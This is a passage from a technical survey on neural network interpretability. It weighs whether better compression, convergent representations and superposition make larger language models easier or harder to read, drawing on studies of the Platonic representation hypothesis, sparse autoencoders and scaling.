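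Better compression can therefore make a network easier or harder to read. Representing color and shape separately, when they vary independently, improves compression and makes the network easier to read, as with the small transformers that tracked five sources separately. Storing rare features in the remaining gaps also improves compression but makes the network harder to read. Composition alone is not enough when a layer represents two objects at once, because the features "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" do not show which color belongs to which shape. The network needs some additional code for these pairings, which a researcher also has to find.

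Features that never occur together are the easiest to pack. Memorized training examples are an extreme case, because a network processes only one input at a time. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 examples to evenly spaced directions around a circle. With a suitable negative bias, each direction gives a positive reading only for its own example, so all 1,000 fit into two dimensions. This requires high precision, since the correct reading exceeds the next highest by only 0.00002.

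According to *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), Henighan and colleagues used the toy model in 2023 to connect superposition with overfitting and with double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as models or datasets grow. They are connected because a network can store a whole training example as if it were a feature. This can lower the training loss more than storing general features when there are few examples, but as the number of examples grows, they no longer fit, and general features become the better use of the space. Even if a researcher recovers the direction for a memorized example, it will mean little to anyone without that example at hand.

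## Whether good compressors converge on the same concepts, and on human ones

A code with separate features for color and shape is easy to read because people already sort objects by color and shape. But a network could also save space by dividing the world into parts that nobody has a word for. Compression rewards structure, but the optimists' reply to the density argument also requires that networks that compress well find roughly the same structure as one another, and that people use that structure too. Networks could share a structure that people don't use.

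### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data with different objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and a good enough network would learn to represent the reality that produces them.

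Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks can also express a solution that smaller ones only approximate in different ways. Olah gives a similar explanation for why stronger models might be easier to read. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh's group expects this tendency to grow with size. In the grokking experiments, though, much of the pressure toward simplicity came from weight decay, which the experimenters had added.

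Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealized world made of discrete events. Their proof concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. The best such network arranges its representations so that the dot product of observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

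log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If "snow" and "cold" each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.2%, they co-occur 20 times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information is log 20, or about 3.0. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, and no two events shared either, images would co-occur exactly as often as their captions. A network trained on the images and one trained on the captions would then learn the same similarities. But real captions leave things out, and some sentences have no picture, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech".

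The dimensions of two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in a vision model's representation and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model's. The score is the average share of these neighbors that match. It is 1 if they all match and about 0.01 if the two representations are unrelated.

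Language models that compressed web text into fewer bits per byte also had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. This is direct evidence for the optimists because it measures compression itself. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the strong models had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. But the similarity score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, meaning fewer than two in ten nearest neighbors matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

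### Correcting the scores for size

Larger models can look more similar than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Some similarity scores rise with width even for unrelated random vectors, when the number of dimensions is large compared with the number of examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to match by accident. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, up from 144 for two 12-layer models.

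To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles, they took the level c that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − c) / (1 − c),

with negative values set to zero. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if chance alone can easily produce 0.50.

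Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), a common score based on all the pairwise similarities, seemed to rise steadily with the language model's capability. After it, the correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbors, but that there is little evidence they converge on the overall geometry. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

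Structure beyond local neighborhoods may also survive the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length for each model, then counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole dataset, but it also kept its upward trend after the correction. Its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

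You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbor counted for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models, on a common scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. A neighbor whose distances differ by 10% counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, for 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01. On average, the models kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of their original neighbor scores at these settings. Those figures are about what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 15 to 20%. The trend toward more agreement in larger models also flattened as the test became stricter.

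### Fifteen million candidates

A more serious problem is that the test used only 1,024 images. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car might be any other vehicle, so two models can match because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million candidates. The vision model then found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. The score for ten neighbors dropped from 0.135 to 0.008.

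Koepke et al. checked that the larger collection alone was not the cause. Pairs of language models, or pairs of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same conditions. The vision-language score also stayed stable when the neighborhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all candidates. Image and text models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. You et al. used the original 1,024 pairs, so their tree doesn't test this finer structure.

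Longer captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, agreement improved until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then stalled. Even with long captions, the full sets of distances in vision and language models correlated only 51 to 58% as strongly as those in different vision models. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals whose different senses give each its own perceptual world.

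Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend held for newer models, using 55 language models in all. The trend did not hold on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The line still had some predictive value on the language-modeling test Wikitext (R² of 0.49) and the commonsense test HellaSwag (R² of 0.30). Convergence thus seems to follow compression more closely than capability, which fits the evidence that much recent capability came without lower loss. Post-training does not fully explain the result, because the trend also failed on the reasoning benchmarks when they included only base models.

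Lowering loss on text may also be a slow way to reach a representation shared with vision. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict the representation of one view of something from another view, instead of predicting raw words or pixels. The paper proves that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. Next-token prediction pairs parts of a single document, which are often about different things. With pairs that showed the same scene, a text network needed 42 times fewer training samples to reach the same alignment with vision. The choice of pairs can evidently matter more than the size of the network, since one such network with 109 million weights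 aligned better with two leading image encoders than every language model tested, up to 72 billion weights.

### Using one model's state in another

For the density argument, it matters more whether language models converge with one another. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether one model can use another's representations, because a high similarity score doesn't establish that. When a language model reads "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a state at the word "Germany" that later layers use to look up "Berlin". The researchers took the state a different model built at "France", converted it, and replaced the "Germany" state with it. The transfer worked if the first model then answered "Paris".

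The conversion was deliberately simple:

z_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A).

The map subtracts the donor model's average state μ_A, applies a rotation R and a single scale factor s, and adds the recipient's average μ_B. A rotation can't stretch one direction relative to another, so the map works only if the two models arrange their states in nearly the same shape. Cheng and colleagues fitted it on fewer than 5,000 facts per pair of models and tested it on facts about other subjects.

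Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the median success rate was 41%. Inserting the recipient's own "France" state worked 55% of the time, so the other model's state was about three-quarters as effective. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible conversions rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can stretch and skew the states as well as rotate them, did significantly better than rotation for one pair and worse for 11. A rotation that used only 256 dimensions of each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

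This is the best evidence for convergence among language models, because the recipient's own layers had to use the result. The experiment covers only 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and only facts that both models could recall. Both models were probably also trained on much of the same web text, so the experiment can't show whether they converged because of how the world is or because of the text they shared.

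### Color words near the efficient limit

Whether the shared structure is also a human one depends partly on whether human concepts are efficient codes themselves. The information bottleneck offers a way to measure this. It treats a set of categories as a compromise between complexity, the number of bits a category name carries about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy, the amount the name tells a listener about the thing itself. For color, a speaker has a color M in mind and says a word W, from which a listener tries to infer the color in the world, U. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

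I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where I is the mutual information, in bits, and β sets how much accuracy is worth.

Suppose the speaker has to name 330 equally common color chips. With a single word for all of them, the speaker sends zero bits and the listener learns nothing, while a separate name for each chip takes 8.4 bits. Two words that each cover half the chips take one bit. If one word means the warm colors and the other the cool ones, the listener learns roughly what the color looks like. If the speaker assigned the chips to the two words at random, the words would still take one bit, but the listener would learn almost nothing about the color's appearance, because each word would cover colors from every region of color space. Limited capacity therefore favors categories of similar colors, provided that a guess close to the right color counts as partly correct.

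The World Color Survey recorded how speakers in 110 nonindustrialized societies name color chips. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) calculated the best accuracy possible at each level of complexity and found that languages lie close to this limit. Small changes in β, which sets the tradeoff between complexity and accuracy, explained much of the difference between languages on their own. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicates the result and notes that languages cluster toward the simpler end of the range.

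Neural networks can develop color vocabularies that balance complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found this when a listener network had to identify colors from a speaker network's messages. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, also obtained efficient vocabularies by having networks both communicate and learn from earlier generations.

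These experiments suggest that human-like categories don't require a human brain. But Chaabouni and colleagues found that the efficiency depended crucially on discrete messages. The layers inside a language model pass continuous vectors to one another, so there is no similar pressure toward a few word-like categories.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also measured the closeness of colors in a space designed to match human vision. Human color words are therefore efficient for human eyes, and a system that judged similarity differently would need other categories to be efficient. For color, at least, text seems to convey how people judge similarity. Huh and colleagues report that distances between colors in language models resemble the distances people perceive, and that the resemblance grows as models get larger and predict text better.

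### Tighter categories than people use

The result is less encouraging for everyday categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three psychology datasets from the 1970s into one with 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird. The paper then took the representations of these words from more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion weights, and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that forms compact clusters.

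Agreement between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for the models' best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights that fills in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, simple word vectors from before the transformer, came close to modern models. Human category boundaries are apparently easy to learn from text, and greater size did little to improve the match.

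The models did worse within categories. For most of them, the correlation between human typicality ratings and closeness in the model's representation was below 0.2. These correlations come from the input embeddings, so they are weak evidence about the later layers. A network could also represent typicality along a separate direction, which would barely affect the overall distances.

To compare how efficiently models and people categorize, Shani and colleagues used an objective related to the information bottleneck:

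L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the center of its category).

The first term is the number of bits that the category C gives about the item X, which is about 5.1 bits for 34 categories of equal size. The second term measures how spread out the categories are. A lower L means a better compromise between the two, and the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep statistically inefficient categories because those categories are more useful.

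This result need not conflict with the finding that human color words are nearly optimal, because the two studies measure efficiency against different standards. Zaslavsky and colleagues used distances that match human perception. Shani and colleagues' second term uses distances between embeddings, and k-means chooses its clusters to make those same distances small. Categories that people formed for other reasons would almost inevitably score worse. The comparison is good evidence that language models represent similarity differently than people do, but much weaker evidence that people compress badly or that the models have discarded the distinctions people make.

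### Better predictions, poorer fit to readers

Reading times can test whether better compression makes a model's expectations more like people's. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the word, and pretraining minimizes average surprisal. People generally take longer to read words with high surprisal, so researchers can check how well a model's surprisal predicts reading times. For years, studies found that models with lower perplexity gave better predictions.

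Oh and Schuler reported the opposite for larger transformers in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022). Among other errors, the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. A model that has read a name many times can predict it more easily than most readers can.

Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, varied model size and the amount of training data separately to find where the trend reverses. Most models of contemporary size fitted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and less well after that. Newly trained smaller models also fitted less well once their perplexity fell below a certain point. Oh attributes the poorer fit of large models mainly to the massive amounts of data they are trained on. Developers now use trillions of tokens.

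So better compression makes a model's predictions more like people's up to a point, then less. This resembles the rise and fall in Olah's graph, although comparing a model with human reading times tests what it predicts, not how it predicts it. A model could predict a name that surprises most people simply because it has stored more facts, even if it stores them in variables that people would recognize.

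### What a reader gains when models agree

None of the similarity scores depend on which directions a network uses. Huh and colleagues describe a representation f by the dot products between its vectors, and a rotation R leaves these unchanged:

(Rf(x))·(Rf(y)) = f(x)·f(y).

Suppose one network has a separate neuron for every feature, and a second is a rotated copy that spreads each feature over all its neurons. The two would agree perfectly, but only the first would be readable neuron by neuron. Two networks could also agree perfectly even if both packed hundreds of features into each dimension.

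Agreement between networks doesn't settle what a representation is about, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs when a network processes horses and also cows on a dark night, it might stand for "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might stand for "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second network wouldn't show which is correct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that Huh and colleagues' underlying reality is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

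Convergence could still save researchers a lot of work. If they had labeled the meaningful directions in one language model, they might be able to transfer many of those labels to another model with a rotation. The blogger tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 29, 2026) that the Platonic hypothesis is right and that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones.

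Cheng and colleagues' results support this idea only for knowledge that both models have. If a stronger model predicts better because it has a concept the weaker one lacks, the two models have no matching states for fitting a rotation, and the weaker model may have no equivalent to translate the concept into. The guarantee for natural latents has a similar limit.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. That would weaken the case for a single representation of reality, but it would make the models easier for people to read, because their shared concepts would be ones people had put there.

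## Whether larger models pack their features more tightly

Even familiar concepts are hard to extract if a network packs hundreds of them into each dimension. Whether the packing gets tighter as models improve, as pessimists expect, depends on how developers improve them. A developer can widen the layers, which gives the features more room, or get layers of the same width to hold more features, for example by training for longer. The density argument predicts tighter packing mainly in the second case, because density rises in a wider model only if the number of features grows faster than the number of dimensions.

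People who talk about "larger models" often don't distinguish models that are only larger from models that are also more capable. In one online discussion, a commenter weakly bet that larger models are harder to read, even after allowing for the extra capabilities to study. Another expected a larger model with the same capability to have less superposition and therefore be easier to read. Both could be right. At equal capability, the larger model has more room for roughly the same features, but developers usually build larger models to make them more capable.

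### What extra width does to overlap

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies how a network's loss depends on its width. It uses a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are much more common than others, as words are in a language. Weight decay controls the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features to almost nothing, while a reversed form pushes every direction toward length 1, so the network keeps all the features.

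With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features almost perfectly and ignores the rest. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and the network stores the r most common features, the loss is about

(4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over all i > r,

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. How quickly this falls as the network widens depends on the data. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^1.2 and there are very many features, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

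With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference, which depends on how much the features' directions overlap. Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair has a squared overlap of at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)).

The squared overlap between directions can be as low as about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, if there are many more directions than dimensions. With 50,000 directions, the minimum is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00023 in 4,000, so a network four times as wide can have about a quarter of the squared overlap. In the simulations, the loss also fell roughly as 1/m for three very different frequency distributions. It fell faster only when the frequency of the i-th most common feature dropped off more steeply than about 1/i^1.5.

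The number of features has little effect on this limit. With 500,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, it rises only from 0.00023 to 0.00025. A wider model can therefore hold more features per dimension and still have less overlap between any two of them. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions can all have the minimum overlap, or about 8 million when m is 4,000. In Liu and colleagues' networks, the number of strongly represented features grew roughly as m²/2, until it included all of them. Doubling the width thus doubled the number of strongly represented features per dimension and halved their squared overlaps.

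How well features can be recovered also depends on how many are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg et al., 2026) distinguishes between representing features and making them accessible to a linear readout. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports that a single linear map that works for every combination of k active features needs a width of nearly k². Ignoring constants and logarithms, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 64 active features, and quadrupling the width only doubles that number. A larger model that used many more features at once could therefore become harder to read linearly, even if its feature directions overlapped less.

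### Four families of language models

Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They examined the language-model head, the final matrix that converts activations into predictions, and treated each token as a feature. The head has one row per token, and the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. To separate the effect of width from the unpredictability of text, they fitted the loss to

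L = C/m^a + L₀,

and found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width.

The published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives a similar exponent. The models' loss falls as the number of weights to the power −0.35, and the number of weights grows as the width to the power 2.52. Loss therefore falls as the width to the power −0.88, again close to −1.

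This is evidence that a lower loss doesn't always require a denser code. If the number of features stays fixed, a wider model has less overlap and fewer features per dimension. In the language-model head, that number is the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens means 50 features per dimension at a width of 1,000 and 12.5 at a width of 4,000. Inside the network, however, the number of features isn't fixed, and a larger model may have learned many that a smaller one lacks.

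By the Chinchilla figures, a model with ten times as many weights has layers only about 2.5 times as wide. Density would quadruple if the number of features grew in proportion to the weights, but would fall if it grew less than 2.5 times. Liu and colleagues also note that models between 70 billion and 700 billion weights seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which adds weights without making each layer wider.

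The matching exponents also don't establish that interference causes the loss. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier toy model that predicts the same loss, proportional to 1/m, because wider networks average out noise over more weights. They consider that model relevant mainly to networks with excess capacity. They also assume that the loss from processing text in the transformer layers falls about as fast as the loss from representing it. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the head, but not that they identify a mechanism for the whole network.

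Some overlap may also be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that features can have overlapping directions because they are related. If "dog" and "wolf" point in similar directions, what the network learns about one carries over to the other. A reader might use such overlap to work out what an unfamiliar feature means, so average overlap is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to read.

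*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) varies the width of the toy model more systematically. Narrow networks drop some features entirely, even when all features are equally common and important, while wide networks represent every one. Once a network is wide enough to represent every feature, widening it further can only reduce the number of features per dimension. A language model may never be that wide, because text contains so many rare names, facts and phrases. Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether the share of features in superposition vanishes as width grows.

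When researchers disabled a single neuron that tracks the context of a text, the loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model depends much less on that neuron, but it is hard to tell why. It might spread the same feature over many neurons, which would make the model harder to read neuron by neuron, or it might have several clear neurons that do similar work.

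### Packing more into the same width

In the toy model, Liu and colleagues found that networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss than equally wide networks with weaker superposition, which supports the pessimists. They therefore suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They interpret the good results of nGPT, an architecture that keeps activations and the rows of its weight matrices at a fixed length, as a possible example. A developer who followed this advice would lower the loss by packing features more tightly, as the density argument says.

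Mixture-of-experts models show a similar tradeoff. Each expert is a smaller network, and a router sends each input to only a few experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave each of their toy networks 100 equally important features and a total of 20 dimensions. One network was dense, so it used all 20 dimensions for every input, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

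The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell toward one as the number of experts increased. Features in different experts don't interfere unless both experts are active. In a related experiment, the sharp jumps between ignoring a feature, giving it a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension also disappeared. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that such models could be more interpretable without performing worse. In their experiment, though, the dense network always restored the features somewhat better. The difference in loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 and shrank as the number of experts increased.

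Many large language models, including Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini, use mixtures of experts, so the number of weights alone is an especially poor guide to how tightly they pack their features. However, the toy model leaves out the residual stream. All the experts in a transformer write their results to this stream, where features from different experts still have to share dimensions.

### Counting effective features

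Comparing trained networks is difficult because nobody has a list of their features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number with a sparse autoencoder. They run many inputs through it and calculate pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to learned direction i. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

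and dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. Four directions with equal shares count as four effective features. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they count as only 3.4, because the network uses some of them less. If the layer has two neurons, that makes 1.7 effective features per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that each squeezed 20 features into five neurons. The estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. This validates the measure for networks whose features are few and known, but a language model has many more rare features.

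A long tail of rare features hardly affects the effective number of features. Suppose 1,000 common features account for 99% of the activation and a million rare ones account for the remaining 1%, with equal shares within each group. The effective number is then only about 1,130. If a larger model added a million rare features at the same width, as pessimists worry it would, this measure would rise by just 13%.

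Better prediction can come with less packing. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and found that the number of effective features fell sharply when the network began to answer unseen problems correctly. Its width stayed the same, so the features were less densely packed. This is an exception to the expectation that a network of fixed width packs in more features as it learns more. However, a language model that replaces memorized cases with a rule can use the space it saves for other features.

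In other tasks, the networks hardly packed their features at all. Transformers used about 12 effective features to reverse short sequences and about 10 to sort them. When Bereska and colleagues gave the networks fewer dimensions than effective features, performance collapsed and superposition did not increase. This is probably because these tasks need the same features on nearly every input, whereas superposition works only if the features are sparse.

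Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature needs several neurons as backup, which leaves room for fewer features. Marshall and Kirchner had found that dropout leads to more redundant codes. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of density, because a network can spread each feature over more neurons while representing fewer features.

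Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition in some networks and increased it in others. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to such examples, as Elhage and colleagues proposed, the training should always reduce it. In Bereska and colleagues' image classifiers, the training as much as doubled the number of effective features when there were only two classes and cut it by as much as 60% when there were ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, including on the ten-class problems, while the narrowest ones lost them. Extra width can therefore lead a network to represent more features, so we can't assume that their number stays fixed as models grow.

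The only language model in the study was Pythia-70M, in which an early layer held the most features. The paper's text reports 5,600 effective features for that layer, or about 11 per neuron, but a figure caption reports 10,000, or 20 per neuron. Either figure suggests superposition, but a single small model can't show how density changes with size. Bereska and colleagues also warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder and are best for comparing networks analyzed in the same way.

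### Larger models, larger dictionaries

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compared how large a dictionary (the autoencoder's set of learned directions) language models of different sizes need. They fixed the number of directions that may be active at once. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

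For GPT-4, they fitted a formula for the error with n directions and k active at once:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With k = 32, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11%. At 16 million directions, that term is 0.10 and the second, which doesn't depend on n, is 0.20. By this fit, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave two-thirds of that error. Shi and colleagues caution that the constant is extrapolated and its cause is unknown, so it isn't a proven limit on what people can recover.

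This is good evidence that larger models take more compute to analyze with this method, but weaker evidence that they pack their features more tightly. Larger models are also wider, so a larger dictionary need not mean more directions per dimension. If a larger model uses more features at once, an autoencoder with a fixed k will leave more of them out, which will raise the error even if the features are not packed more tightly.

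In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token. Many directions were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Directions in the dictionary | Share dead | Directions still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
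| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of different sizes on the same model, and the largest had more than 11 times as many working directions as the smallest. They found that a dictionary must be larger to include a separate direction for a rarer concept. The number of directions they count therefore depends partly on how much computing they use to look for rare concepts.

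The number of features found also depends on how finely the dictionary divides them. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved individual directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information in a different form. In some cases, one direction had split into two more specific ones. Counting all the moved directions as new features would overstate how much the network represents.

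Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 directions on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Leask and colleagues had found close matches for 94% of the directions in a much smaller dictionary. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't show that agreement declines with size, but the contrast makes it risky to treat a large dictionary as a list of a model's features.

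### Choosing a dictionary by description length

One way to avoid an arbitrary dictionary size is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. If L₀ directions out of D are active on a token, describing the activation takes at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each direction's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to identify it. For GPT-2, they give a description of 1,405 bits per token with B = 7. That is what the formula gives for 65 active directions out of 25,000. Storing all 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

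The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one direction for every possible text. Only one direction is then active at a time, but identifying it takes as many bits as identifying the text. For 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 2,000 bits. The shortest description lies between these extremes, and Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. In the GPT-2 example, doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active direction, so it shortens the description only if the number of active directions falls from 65 to about 62. Splitting one feature into two more specific ones often won't reduce the number that much.

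Description length is another way to measure density. In this example, 1,405 bits over 768 dimensions is 1.8 bits per dimension. Suppose a larger model needed a dictionary 1,000 times as large, with the same number of active directions and the same precision. The description would grow by only 46%. If the model were also twice as wide, it would have 500 times as many directions per dimension but fewer bits per dimension. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a code that is less dense by this measure. People would still have to label 25 million directions, up from 25,000.

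### Would a random network look readable too?

Neither a short description nor a plausible label proves that the directions belong to the network. In a common automated test, a language model describes what activates a direction, and the score depends on how well this description predicts the activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate trained transformers from those with random weights. A random network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the text, which contains many patterns that a description can capture.

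Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different control. They kept the trained language model but froze or restricted part of the autoencoder so that its directions stayed random or close to random. Shi and colleagues summarize the results:

| Test | Trained dictionary | Random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
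| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training continued for the other parts of the autoencoder, so these controls were not completely random. They did markedly worse in another experiment, which tested whether a few edits could control a specific behavior in GPT-2.

Networks that play board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know the true state of the board. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on a chess network scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while those trained on a random network of the same design scored 0.01. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find something a network has learned. But linear probes, which are simple readouts trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some information that was easy to recover.

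Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on a case where the density was known, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular types explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions in a related test. If a larger model looks harder to read, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder rather than how the model represents its features.

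A fair comparison between model sizes would need a random control for each size and a way to count features that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Shi and colleagues propose fixing a list of features, a type of readout and an acceptable error, then dividing the number of listed features that can be read within that error by the width of the layer. A result above one would show superposition for that list. In their survey, they found no such measurement for any trained network, let alone for a series of models that differ in width or training length. The list would also have to include rare features, since a larger model is most likely to add those.

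## Networks made sparser or smaller on purpose

Existing models differ in size, data and training, so it is difficult to tell from them whether density makes a network harder to read. Some researchers have instead changed the density deliberately. If denser codes predict better but are harder to read, then forcing a network to be sparse should raise its loss, and making it smaller should make it harder to read.

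### Softmax linear units

An early attempt at Anthropic changed only the function that neurons apply to their inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons and softmax converts it into positive shares that add up to 1. Strong inputs suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron gets through almost intact, since (4, 0, 0, 0) barely changes. A feature spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

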